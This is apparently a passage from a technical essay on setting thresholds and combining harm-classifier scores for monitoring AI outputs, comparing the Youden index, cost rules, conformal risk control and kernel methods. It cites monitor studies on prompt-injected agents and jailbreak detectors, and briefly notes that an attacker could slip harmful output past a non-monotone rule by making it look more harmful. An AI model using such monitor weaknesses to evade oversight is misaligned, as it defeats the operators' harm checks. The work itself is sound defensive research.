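As with the Youden index, any increasing function of the likelihood ratio works equally well, so one combined score can serve every operator, whatever their false-alarm limits or costs. An operator who hires more reviewers can lower the threshold without combining the classifiers again.

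This no longer holds if the operator allows only weighted sums and the likelihood ratio is not an increasing function of any weighted sum. The best weights can then depend on the limit. Meisner, Carone and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, choose the weights and threshold together to maximise sensitivity while keeping the false-positive rate within a set limit. Counting errors gives a function with sudden jumps, which is hard to optimise, so they replace each jump with a smooth curve. They prove that with enough data the false-positive rate stays within the limit and the sensitivity approaches the best any weighted sum can reach.

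In an invented example, researchers combined three medical markers, one of them pure noise, using 400 sick and 400 healthy people, and tested the results on 10,000 of each. At a false-positive rate of 20%, weights from logistic regression, the usual method, caught 18% of the sick. Weights that maximised the area under the whole ROC curve caught 24%, and weights chosen for the 20% limit caught 34%. Random guessing would have caught 20%, so logistic regression did worse than chance at this limit. The researchers built the example to show what can go wrong, and even the best of the three weighted sums was weak. In the running example, by contrast, the likelihood ratio rises with the plain sum of the two scores, so equal weights are best at every limit.

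### Putting costs into the Youden index

Another way to bring in costs is to change J itself. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Biomarkers selection and combination based on the weighted Youden index*, give sensitivity a weight w between 0 and 1 and specificity the remaining 1 − w. The weighted Youden index is

J_w = max over t of {2 × [w × sensitivity(t) + (1 − w) × specificity(t)] − 1}.

With w = 0.5 this is the ordinary J. The best threshold is where w × f₁(t) = (1 − w) × f₀(t), provided the two weighted curves cross only once. At that point the likelihood ratio is (1 − w)/w, so the weighted index leads to the cost rule if the operator chooses w such that

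w/(1 − w) = (M × π) / (F × (1 − π)).

*Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* accounts for the costs and base rate by maximising sensitivity + R × specificity, where R is the right-hand side of the cost rule.

An operator can easily choose a bad w by ignoring the base rate. Sun and colleagues note that doctors may want extra weight on sensitivity when a missed diagnosis could be severe, and they test w = 0.6 as well as 0.5. This makes sense when many of the people tested are ill. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, however, w = 0.6 treats one miss as being as bad as about 15,000 false alarms. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms should choose w = 0.09, which gives specificity ten times the weight of sensitivity. Specificity gets the larger weight because harmless outputs are so much more common, even though this operator considers a miss far worse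 than a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds for their Gemini probes in a similar way. They minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on datasets that test for overtriggering, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on harmless prompts that are hard to tell from attacks. If we ignore the hard prompts and assume one dataset of each other kind, the false-positive rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate, so the probe should flag at a likelihood ratio of 10. If 1 in 10,000 real prompts were an attack, a miss would then count as much as about 1,000 false alarms, as in the second row of the table above. If attacks were 1 in a million, it would count as much as about 100,000, because weights on error rates, like J, imply a cost ratio that changes with the base rate.

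In simulations with 1,000 datasets per setting, Sun and colleagues compared their method with a common form of logistic regression followed by a separate choice of threshold. The two performed about equally well when the data followed a logistic model, but their method did substantially better when the link between the markers and the disease was complicated. Both methods set the threshold to maximize the same weighted index, so the advantage came from also using that index to choose the weights of the sum.

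### Measuring performance at low false-positive rates

A developer who expects strict false-alarm limits also needs a way to compare classifiers under them. Classifiers are usually compared by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random harmful output scores higher than a random harmless one. Most of this area comes from false-positive rates that no operator would accept. False-positive rates from 0.1% to 1% take up less than 1% of the horizontal axis.

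Cunningham and colleagues use log-scale AUROC instead. They plot sensitivity against the logarithm of the false-positive rate and take the area between 0.1% and 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They also considered measuring sensitivity at one fixed false-positive rate, but found this too noisy.

The running example shows how much the scale matters:

| Score | AUROC | Average sensitivity on the log scale, 0.1% to 10% | Sensitivity at 0.1% |
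|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.93 | 0.44 | 17% |
| Both combined | 0.98 | 0.74 | 46% |

Ordinary AUROC makes the gain from combining the classifiers look small, but at a false-alarm limit of 0.1% the combined score catches almost three times as much harm. A log scale for the false-alarm rate shows this gain, but it doesn't set a threshold, and it gives each tenfold range of rates equal weight whether or not the operator's limit lies there.

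Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a case in which a probe's AUROC fell while its performance at a false-positive limit improved. The probe used a model's activations to predict whether the model would refuse a request. Training it for false-positive rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At thresholds meant for a 10% limit, however, sensitivity rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false-positive rate fell. A similar attempt for a 5% limit failed, lowering sensitivity from 71.9% to 57.4%, so training for a narrow range does not reliably help. Gao had also seen the test results before trying either version.

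### Thresholds with a guarantee

An operator who sets the threshold at the score that exactly 0.1% of a sample reaches will often exceed 0.1% in use, because samples vary by chance. Risk control methods allow for this variation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies them to monitors that score a response or conversation repeatedly as it unfolds. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the harm score passes the threshold, so a harmless conversation counts as at most one false alarm, however many of its steps would have triggered the monitor.

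Their simpler method, conformal risk control, tries each possible threshold on n harmless examples that were not used to train the classifier. If k of them would raise an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit.

The operator takes the most sensitive acceptable threshold. The false-positive rate then stays within the limit on average across possible samples, though it may exceed the limit for the sample actually drawn. A stricter method accepts a threshold only if an upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is within the limit, so that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most, say, 5%.

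Both kinds of guarantee need a minimum number of harmless examples. For the average guarantee, setting k = 0 in the formula gives the minimum. For the guarantee with 95% confidence, Gao gives the minimum as log(0.05)/log(1 − limit).

| False-alarm limit | Harmless examples for the average guarantee | Harmless examples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

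With only this many examples, the operator has to set the threshold so high that none of them raises an alarm. A threshold that high may catch very little harmful output. More examples allow a lower threshold.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on wrong answers to mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful conversations and responses. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits. On one harmful set, where the classifier was trained for this task, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful cases. On the other, where the classifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard, the monitor caught less than 80% at every limit. They conclude that a monitor can only be as good as its score. They also compared their fixed threshold with a more elaborate method that estimates likelihood ratios at every step. That method caught more on the second harmful set and less on the first, and it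 raised alarms later on both sets.

These results are encouraging for a method that needs only one number, but the false-positive limits were loose. In one experiment they ranged from 5% to 50%, and at 5% the running example would produce about 50,000 false alarms per million outputs. The method can also guarantee a maximum miss rate instead of a maximum false-positive rate, but the operator then needs harmful examples, which are much harder to collect.

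The guarantee also assumes that the calibration examples resemble the cases the monitor will be used on. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model agent reads a document or message containing planted instructions. The monitors predicted from the model's activations or from the visible text whether it would obey those instructions. Thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of test cases. For the main activation monitor, chance alone would give a result this bad less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases must have differed from the calibration cases.

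Another of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Part of the gap may arise because the AUROC treats each attempt separately, while the limit applies to sets of ten attempts at the same task. If each of ten independent attempts has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. An operator who promises users a 5% limit per task therefore has to calibrate the threshold on whole tasks.

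### What the choice changes in practice

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, compare threshold rules directly. Their detector measures how similar a prompt is to the closest of 13,811 known jailbreak prompts in English. They tried it on four benchmarks in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. One rule aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and another maximised sensitivity and specificity together, much like the Youden index. A third rule, which minimised the two error rates, gave nearly the same results as the second. The English results for the first two rules were:

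| Benchmark | Caught under the 1% limit | False-positive rate | Caught under the Youden-like rule | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.2% | 1.3% | 78.0% | 28.4% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 0.4% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 41.0% | 17.0% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 1.0% | 49.9% | 29.3% |

On benchmark 2, where the detector separates attacks from harmless prompts almost perfectly, all the rules gave the same threshold. The choice of rule matters on the other three benchmarks, where the 1% limit misses most attacks and the Youden-like rule flags between a sixth and a third of harmless prompts.

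The cost rule gives a way to choose between the strict and loose thresholds. On benchmark 1, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches another 50.8% of attacks and flags another 27.1% of harmless prompts, a ratio of 1.9. If half of all prompts were attacks, as in a balanced test set, the loose threshold would be worthwhile even if a miss were only about half as bad as a false alarm. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a miss would have to be about 5,300 times as bad, so a detector and threshold that seem reasonable on a benchmark can be unusable in ordinary traffic.

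### When the Youden threshold may be right

A defender of J can accept the cost rule and argue that 9,999 to 1 is a reasonable ratio for very grave harms. If checking a false alarm costs $1 and the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the Youden threshold is right when the average miss costs $9,999. A working recipe for a nerve agent could easily cause more damage than that on average, even if few of the people who obtained it used it. If the average miss cost $100,000, the Youden threshold would be too strict, and the best threshold in the running example would be 0.73, which catches 99% of the harmful outputs and flags 23% of the harmless ones.

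But the Youden ratio depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for insults as for nerve agents if both are equally common, and few operators would pay $9,999 to stop an insult. If the base rate fell to 1 in a million, the Youden threshold would be right only for misses that cost $999,999. The rule may suit some harms at some base rates, but an operator can tell only by estimating the costs and the base rate, which J was supposed to make unnecessary. A rough estimate is usually enough. In the running example, a tenfold error in the cost ratio moves the threshold by only 0.77, although this still changes the number of false alarms considerably.

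The case for J is stronger when a flag only sends the output to a second check. Smits accepts this for medical screening, where a positive result only leads to a visit to the doctor. For language models, the second check can be a more expensive classifier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the total cost as the cost of the first classifier plus f times the cost of the second, where f is the share of harmless texts that the first sends to the second. At the Youden threshold in the running example, f is 6.7%. If running the second classifier on everything would add 25% to the cost of the monitored model, running it on 6.7% of outputs adds only about 1.7%. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ sends a similar share, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second stage, and its final threshold is calibrated to refuse 0.1%.

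A false-positive rate of several per cent can therefore be acceptable at the first stage, provided the second stage removes nearly all the false alarms. It would have to clear 98.5% of them to reduce 66,800 to 1,000. The cost rule also favours a low first threshold, because a false alarm costs very little and a harmful output that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If people did the second check instead, each false alarm would cost far more and the operator should raise the threshold, but the threshold chosen by the Youden index would still be 1.5.

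## The case for nonlinear combination with kernels

An operator can apply the cost rule or a false-alarm limit to any combined score. The best score for either is the likelihood ratio, but nobody knows it for real harm scores, so operators have to estimate it from labelled outputs. The usual shortcut is to assume that a weighted sum is good enough. Xu and colleagues object that researchers use weighted sums of medical markers mostly because they are easy to compute and interpret, with little scientific support. Their method can fit curved functions as well as weighted sums, and it chooses the function and the threshold together to maximize J.

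### A straight line and a disc

Xu and colleagues argue from an invented example with two markers, which could equally be two harm scores x₁ and x₂. Both scores have mean 1 among harmful outputs and mean 0 among harmless ones. They follow bell curves with variance 1 and are independent within each group. The squares in the formulas for the bell curves cancel, which leaves a likelihood ratio of

exp(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

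This is at least 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. On a plot of one score against the other, a straight line separates the flagged outputs from the rest, and the plain sum is the best possible combination.

Now give the harmless outputs' scores a variance of 2. The squares no longer cancel, and the likelihood ratio becomes

2 × exp(x₁ + x₂ − 1 − (x₁² + x₂²)/4).

Requiring this to be at least 1 and rearranging gives

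(x₁ − 2)² + (x₂ − 2)² ≤ 4 + 4 ln 2 ≈ 6.77.

The Youden rule therefore flags a disc centred on (2, 2) with a radius of about 2.6, and passes everything outside it.

Xu and colleagues print the formula for the best score with its sign reversed. They flag cases where (x₁² + x₂²)/4 − (x₁ + x₂) is above ln 2 − 1, which would flag everything except the disc. The correct score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁² + x₂²)/4, with a threshold of 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. Their formula for the probability of disease is right, so the error doesn't affect the argument.

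The best weighted sum in this example gives both scores equal weight and flags outputs whose scores add up to at least 0.72. The two rules disagree on some outputs:

| Scores | Likelihood ratio | Disc | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 1.28 | flag | pass |
| (1, 1) | 3.30 | flag | flag |
| (2, 2) | 5.44 | flag | flag |
| (4, −2) | 0.04 | pass | flag |
| (5, 5) | 0.06 | pass | flag |

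The disc has a sensitivity of 82.1% and a false-positive rate of 33.2%, so its J is 0.489. The weighted sum has a sensitivity of 81.8% and a false-positive rate of 36.0%, so its J is 0.458. The curved boundary raises J by only 0.031, even though one group's variance is twice the other's.

### Can a higher score mean a safer output?

An output scored (5, 5) passes under the disc rule, although both scores are far above average even for harmful outputs. Given the assumptions, this is correct, because such a pair of scores is about 17 times as probable for a harmless output as for a harmful one. This might happen with real classifiers if, for example, a guard reacted strongly to vocabulary and gave its very highest scores to harmless training material about weapons.

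It would still be unwise for a monitor to pass such outputs. Only about 0.013% of harmless outputs have both scores above 2 and lie outside the disc, so a labelled set of 1,000 harmless outputs would usually contain none. A fitted function's values in that region therefore depend on assumptions about the shape of the curves and hardly at all on data. An attacker who learned the rule could also get a harmful output through by making it look more harmful.

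Overriding the disc to flag every output with both scores above 2 adds only about 130 false alarms per million harmless outputs and lowers J by less than 0.0002. Nearly all of the disc's advantage over the weighted sum comes from other outputs, especially those on which the classifiers disagree, such as (4, −2). Such disagreements are more common among harmless outputs because harmless outputs have more spread-out scores. An operator can also prevent the problem by allowing only monotone rules, under which raising a score never causes a flagged output to pass.

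The opposite problem arises if scores vary more among harmful outputs than among harmless ones. *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations* (Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn, 2026) reports this pattern in four blood markers for liver cancer, all of which varied more among the 208 cancer patients than among the 193 patients with cirrhosis. If we swap the variances in the two-score example, the best rule flags everything outside a disc of the same size centred on (−1, −1), including an output scored (−4, −4), which both classifiers rate as exceptionally safe.

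### How the kernel method works

In practice the operator doesn't know the densities and has only n labelled outputs. Output i has a set of scores xᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is 1 if the output is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The method looks for a function g and a threshold c such that, as far as possible, g(xᵢ) ≥ c for harmful outputs and g(xᵢ) < c for harmless ones.

Maximising J is equivalent to minimising a weighted average error. Suppose n₁ of n outputs are harmful and n₀ are harmless. If each missed harmful output has weight n/n₁ and each false alarm has weight n/n₀, the average error is the miss rate plus the false-positive rate, which equals 1 − J. With 100 harmful outputs among 10,000, a miss has a weight of 100 and a false alarm has a weight of about 1.01.

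**A loss with a slope.** Let u = y × (g(x) − c). This quantity, the margin, is positive when an output is on the right side of the threshold, and its size measures how far the output is from the threshold. Counting errors amounts to using the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. This is hard to minimise, because a small change to g usually moves no output across the threshold and so gives no hint of which way to go. Xu and colleagues replace it with the psi-delta loss,

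L(u) = min{max(δ − u, 0)/δ, 1}.

The ramp loss is 1 for every output on the wrong side of the threshold, then falls linearly to 0 as the margin u rises from 0 to δ. Here δ is set to 0.1. The table compares the ramp loss with the hinge loss, max(1 − u, 0), and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−u)).

| Margin u | 0-1 loss | Psi-delta loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9.00 |
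| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

Because the psi-delta loss never exceeds 1, a single badly mislabelled output can't dominate the fit, as it can with the other two.

**The set of functions.** A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two sets of scores are, and the choice of kernel determines which functions g the method can produce. The linear kernel multiplies the scores pairwise and adds up the products, and it produces only weighted sums. The Gaussian kernel is

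K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2τ²)),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two points. It equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If τ² is 2, for example, the similarity of (1, 1) and (2, 2) is 0.61, and that of (1, 1) and (5, 5) is 0.0003. Xu and colleagues set τ² to the median distance between a positive and a negative case in the training data. The functions that a kernel can produce form its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. For the Gaussian kernel this space contains curves of almost any shape.

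**From functions to numbers.** Searching through all those curves sounds hopeless, but a result called the representer theorem shows that the best one always has the form

g(x) = a₁K(x₁, x) + a₂K(x₂, x) + … + aₙK(xₙ, x).

With a Gaussian kernel, each labelled output contributes a bump centred on its own scores, and the coefficient aᵢ sets the bump's height and whether it points up or down. The method only has to find the n coefficients and the threshold. With a linear kernel, the same formula simplifies to a weighted sum of the scores.

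**The penalty.** With a bump on every output, g could fit the training labels perfectly and still do badly on new outputs. The method therefore adds a penalty of

(λ/2) × Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)

to the average weighted loss. The double sum is large for functions that bend sharply, so a higher λ gives a smoother boundary.

**The search.** The total to be minimised can have several separate low points, because the psi-delta loss isn't convex. (A convex function is bowl-shaped, so any low point is the lowest.) However, the loss is the difference of two convex functions:

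L(u) = max(δ − u, 0)/δ − max(−u, 0)/δ.

The difference-of-convex algorithm starts from some solution and replaces the second function with a straight line that touches it there. This gives a convex problem whose value is never below the true total and equals it at the current solution, so solving it can't make the true total worse. The algorithm repeats this step until the solution stops changing. *A model-free estimation for the covariate-adjusted Youden index* (Xu, Wang and Fang, 2014) gives these steps and acknowledges that the algorithm may not find the best solution overall. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels take about a thousand times as long.

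Xu and colleagues choose λ by five-fold cross-validation, trying 81 values between 0.0001 and 10,000. They divide the training data into five parts, fit the function on four and compute J on the fifth, then repeat this with each part held out in turn. They keep the λ with the highest average J.

The threshold c can also depend on context. In the 2014 paper, Xu and colleagues make it a kernel function of a patient's other characteristics, such as age. An operator could use different thresholds for coding sessions and ordinary chats. Varying thresholds are the main reason to prefer the psi-delta loss. With them, the hinge and logistic losses may not lead to the best rule even with unlimited data, whereas the psi-delta loss does as δ approaches 0.

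### Four simulations

Xu and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of simulated data, each with four markers. They trained on 100, 250 or 500 cases, measured J on 2,000 new cases, and repeated everything 100 times.

In the first simulation, the markers are normally distributed with the same spread and correlations in both groups, so a weighted sum is optimal. The second uses skewed distributions with more spread among the positive cases. In the third, the log-odds of being positive are x₁ + x₂² + x₃³ + x₄⁴ − 1.5, and in the fourth they combine a sine, a cosine, squares and products. The table gives the average J for the Gaussian kernel and for four weighted-sum methods. The normal-theory method assumes normally distributed markers, and the stepwise method adds one marker at a time.

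| Data | Training cases | Gaussian kernel | Linear kernel | Normal-theory | Logistic regression | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bell curves | 100 | 0.572 | 0.604 | 0.633 | 0.628 | 0.555 |
| | 500 | 0.623 | 0.641 | 0.647 | 0.646 | 0.611 |
| Skewed | 100 | 0.612 | 0.636 | 0.573 | 0.648 | 0.447 |
| | 500 | 0.696 | 0.710 | 0.563 | 0.678 | 0.429 |
| Powers | 100 | 0.511 | 0.296 | 0.344 | 0.307 | 0.370 |
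| | 500 | 0.592 | 0.389 | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.417 |
| Sines and products | 100 | 0.529 | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.002 | 0.255 |
| | 500 | 0.682 | 0.209 | 0.189 | 0.011 | 0.307 |

On the equal bell curves, the highest J any rule could reach is about 0.65. The normal-theory method nearly reaches it with 100 cases, while the Gaussian kernel still falls short with 500 because it searches through curved boundaries when the best one is a straight line. On the strongly curved data, the Gaussian kernel does far better than any weighted sum, and more training data doesn't close the gap.

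The skewed data fit Xu and colleagues' argument least well. The groups in these data have different spreads, as in the disc example, yet the linear kernel beats the Gaussian one at every sample size. Unequal spread may make the ideal boundary curved, but fitting a curve helps only if the gain exceeds the loss from the extra estimation error.

Harm scores also probably never look like the data on which the Gaussian kernel does best. In the powers simulation, a very low value of x₂ raises the odds as much as a very high one. Developers train harm classifiers so that a higher score means more harm, and a classifier with the simulation's pattern would be seriously faulty. Much of the gain in that simulation doesn't require a kernel, since a classification tree, which splits the cases on one marker at a time, reached 0.528 on the same data with 500 cases.

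Logistic regression may have done poorly on the sines and products because of its threshold. It produces a weighted sum, as the linear kernel does, but with 500 cases its J was 0.011, compared with 0.209 for the linear kernel. Xu and colleagues don't state the threshold they used. If they flagged cases with a probability above 50%, the usual default, they would have flagged nearly every case, since the formula makes well over half of them positive. J would then be close to 0 however good the weights were. The fairest comparison for the Gaussian kernel's 0.682 is probably the stepwise method's 0.307, which is still a large gap.

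Results also vary a lot between training sets. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.0063 for the Gaussian kernel on equal bell curves with 100 cases, but random variation in the 2,000 test cases alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.017. The published figures are therefore more likely standard errors of the average over 100 repetitions, which would make the true standard deviation about 0.063. An operator with one set of 100 labelled outputs could easily get a J of 0.51 or 0.63 instead of the average 0.57.

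None of the simulations resembles monitoring for rare harm. In the bell-curve and skewed data, half the cases are positive. Xu and colleagues report only J, so the results don't show which method would catch the most harm with the false-positive rate limited to 0.1%.

### The liver data

The only real data in the paper come from 345 men, whom Xu and colleagues divide into 145 with a liver disorder and 200 without. The six markers were five blood tests and the number of alcoholic drinks per day. The best single marker had a J of 0.240. They trained each method on 200 men and tested it on the other 145, over 100 random splits. The Gaussian kernel had the highest J of any method, and Xu and colleagues describe the improvement from nonlinear combination as significant.

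Xu and colleagues' diagnosis labels are almost certainly wrong. According to the dataset's page, *Liver Disorders* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1990), the dataset has no variable for whether someone had a liver disorder. Xu and colleagues used six of its seven fields as markers, so their diagnosis can only be the seventh, which records how the data's creators divided the men into a training set and a test set. Many researchers have mistaken this field for a diagnosis, and *Diagnosing a disorder in a classification benchmark* (McDermott and Forsyth, 2016) found that a large majority of the many hundreds of papers using this dataset as a benchmark had chosen an unsuitable label.

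The Gaussian kernel may well have fitted a real pattern, since chance would not usually produce a J as high as 0.240 from a single marker in a sample this size. But the pattern concerns who ended up in a training set decades ago, so it is not evidence that nonlinear combination helps to diagnose liver disease.

### Moving the threshold

An operator who has fitted g at the Youden threshold may later want far fewer false alarms. Raising the threshold is enough with the likelihood ratio, but it is not guaranteed to be enough with the kernel method.

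Xu and colleagues prove that, as δ approaches 0, the region flagged by the best rule under their loss approaches the ideal Youden region, where the probability of harm is at least the base rate. The proof excludes a thin strip along the boundary, where that probability is almost equal to the base rate. It covers which outputs have g(x) ≥ c, but not how g ranks the outputs inside the region. This is because the loss is 0 for any harmful output with a margin of at least δ, whether that margin is 0.2 or 20, so the ranking of clearly flagged outputs depends only on the kernel and the penalty.

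A strict limit depends on that ranking, which the method does not optimize. To move from the Youden threshold to a limit of 0.1% in the running example, the operator has to use this ranking to discard more than 98% of the false alarms.

The disc example shows how much this can matter. The likelihood ratio is highest at (2, 2), so a perfect score would shrink the disc towards that point as the operator raised the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would catch 0.54% of harmful outputs, which is very little because the scores in this example are weak. Another function could flag the same disc at the Youden threshold, with the same J of 0.489, but peak at (1, 1), where harmful outputs are most common. Adding up bumps centred on labelled outputs could plausibly produce such a function. At the same false-positive rate, it would catch only 0.33% of harmful outputs. If the peak were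 at the edge of the disc, where the likelihood ratio is 1, the rule would do no better at this rate than flagging outputs at random.

### Retraining with different weights

A defender of kernels can answer that the operator should train a new rule for each limit instead of moving the threshold. Only the weights on misses and false alarms would differ between training runs. In effect, this maximises the weighted Youden index of Sun and colleagues, with a kernel function in place of their weighted sum.

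Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves and Confidence Bands for Support Vector Machines*, construct an ROC curve for the support vector machine, a kernel classifier that uses the hinge loss, by training it repeatedly with different relative weights on false positives and false negatives. They prove that with enough data the weighted error of the trained rule approaches the lowest the kernel allows, for all weights at once. An operator who only moves the threshold lacks this kind of guarantee.

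The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and a strict limit on the false-positive rate is hard to meet with a small sample. In the running example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 118, so training has to give the false-positive rate 118 times the weight of the miss rate. With 250 harmful and 250 harmless labelled outputs, three false alarms would then count for more than missing all 250 harmful outputs. At the right threshold, the expected number of false alarms among the 250 harmless outputs is only 0.25, so the data provide very little information about where the boundary should be.

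Luckett and colleagues' simulations also show a weakness of the Gaussian kernel. The true log-odds contained squares and a product of two markers, so no weighted sum was ideal. The table shows the average area under the ROC curve for one of their settings, with 500 cases, 70% of them used for training.

| Markers | Gaussian kernel | Linear kernel | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
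| 5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 10, including 6 of pure noise | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With two markers, the Gaussian kernel easily beats the weighted sums, but with six useless markers added, it falls well behind them. The kernel measures similarity by distance, and every marker counts equally towards that distance, so noise makes similar cases look different. A weighted sum, by contrast, can give a useless marker a weight near 0. Adding a poor guard to a kernel combination could therefore make it worse.

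On real data, Luckett and colleagues used 512 summaries of gene activity and some clinical data to predict which of 323 breast cancer patients would respond to treatment. The area under the curve was 0.74 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.79 for the linear kernel, but the curves were too close together to show which was better. The weights clearly matter, whatever the kernel. Only 22% of the patients responded, and without weights the Gaussian kernel's rule found just 10% of these responders. With suitable weights it found 67%, but also produced more false positives.

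Luckett and colleagues also combined test results from mothers and babies to predict chronic hepatitis C in infants, in a study with only 33 infected babies. Their retrained linear rule had a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%, compared with 58% and 4.3% for a standard antibody test alone. They call this an improvement because the sensitivity is higher, but Youden's J is lower for the combination (0.40) than for the single test (0.54).

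Retraining also has practical drawbacks. When the number of reviewers changes, a new rule must be trained, and because each rule is trained separately, a stricter one may flag an output that a looser one passed. Computing time is less of a problem, since *Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers* (Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz, 2006) gives an algorithm that finds the support vector machines for all cost ratios in about the time it takes to train one. The paper also shows that, for linear classifiers, varying both the training costs and the threshold gives an ROC curve at least as good as varying the threshold alone.

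Bach and colleagues warn that training a linear classifier with the true costs may not give the best classifier for those costs, even with unlimited data, because the training loss differs from the 0-1 loss that matters in use. When the true cost ratio is extreme, the training ratio should almost always be less extreme. They recommend training classifiers with many ratios and choosing the one with the lowest true cost on separate labelled data. The psi-delta loss should suffer less from this mismatch because it stays close to the 0-1 loss, but it makes the search for a classifier harder.

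### Estimating the probability of harm

The other reply is to estimate the probability of harm itself, which gives one score for every threshold. Wang, Shen and Liu (2008) point out in *Probability estimation for large-margin classifiers* that methods built to find a boundary are not designed for this. They train a sequence of rules with different weights and work out the probability from the results. Suppose a rule that weights false alarms 4 times as heavily as misses flags an output, but a rule that weights them 9 times as heavily does not. The first rule flags outputs whose probability of harm is above 80%, and the second flags those above 90%, so this output's probability is between 80% and 90%, and more rules would narrow the range.

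A simpler option is to keep the kernel and change the loss. The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the ranking of clearly flagged outputs affects the fit. With the class weights used for J, the function that minimises the expected logistic loss is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the optimal score under the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Xu and colleagues compared the hinge, logistic and psi-delta losses on the powers data with 500 training cases, and all three performed about equally well. This single simulation suggests that an operator loses little, if any, J by choosing the logistic loss, which also allows the threshold to move.

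One drawback is a larger classifier. With the hinge loss, many of the coefficients aᵢ are exactly 0, so the operator can discard the corresponding labelled outputs and run the classifier faster. Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, show that this advantage disappears when the classifier's output determines the probability unambiguously. With a few hundred labelled outputs and a handful of scores, the extra computation is trivial compared with running a guard model.

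Sewak and colleagues model the two densities instead of using kernels. They stretch or compress each marker's scale until its values follow a bell curve, estimate the correlations within each group, and compute the likelihood ratio from the result. If the correlations differ between the groups, the score includes squares and products of the transformed markers, so the method can produce curved boundaries like the disc. It can produce far fewer shapes than a Gaussian kernel, which should make it more stable with few labels.

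They tested it with four markers and 50 to 200 cases, repeating each setting 1,000 times. When the data followed bell curves with equal spread, all the methods did about equally well. On skewed data, logistic regression lost accuracy and random forests (averages of many classification trees) were unstable in small samples, while their own method stayed accurate. They did not include kernel methods, so it is unclear how the Gaussian kernel would have compared. In another test, the markers tended to be extreme together more often than bell curves allow, and no method fully captured this. That would matter a lot at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because the threshold then lies among the extreme scores and the estimated likelihood ratio depends on how often harmless outputs get several high scores at once.

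## The case for a weighted sum of scores

A kernel method has to learn the shape of the boundary between harmful and harmless outputs from the labels. A weighted sum fixes that shape in advance, so the operator only has to estimate one weight per classifier and a threshold. This is a large advantage with a few hundred labels, and under some conditions fixing the shape does not make the combined score any worse.

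### When a weighted sum is the best possible rule

In *Combining several screening tests*, McIntosh and Pepe (2002) use the term risk score for the probability of disease given all of a patient's test results. They show that no other function of the results has a higher ROC curve at any point. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, because the probability of disease always rises with the likelihood ratio. Decision theorists already knew that the risk score minimises expected loss, but their result doesn't require assigning losses to errors. McIntosh and Pepe conclude that ordinary regression methods, which estimate probabilities, can supply suitable weights for the tests, at least in large samples.

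A weighted sum is therefore optimal whenever the probability of harm rises with it. The best-known case is the one in which the scores follow bell curves with the same spread and correlations in both groups. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average scores of harmful and harmless outputs, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, a table of each classifier's variance and of how each pair of classifiers varies together. The squared terms in the two densities cancel, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

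(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − constant.

Fisher's linear discriminant is a weighted sum of the scores x with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean scores for harmful and harmless outputs and Σ is the covariance within each group. Suppose two classifiers have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of ρ within each group, and their mean scores differ between the groups by d₁ and d₂. Their weights are then proportional to d₁ − ρd₂ and d₂ − ρd₁. A classifier therefore gets more weight when it separates the groups well and less when it repeats what the other classifier measures.

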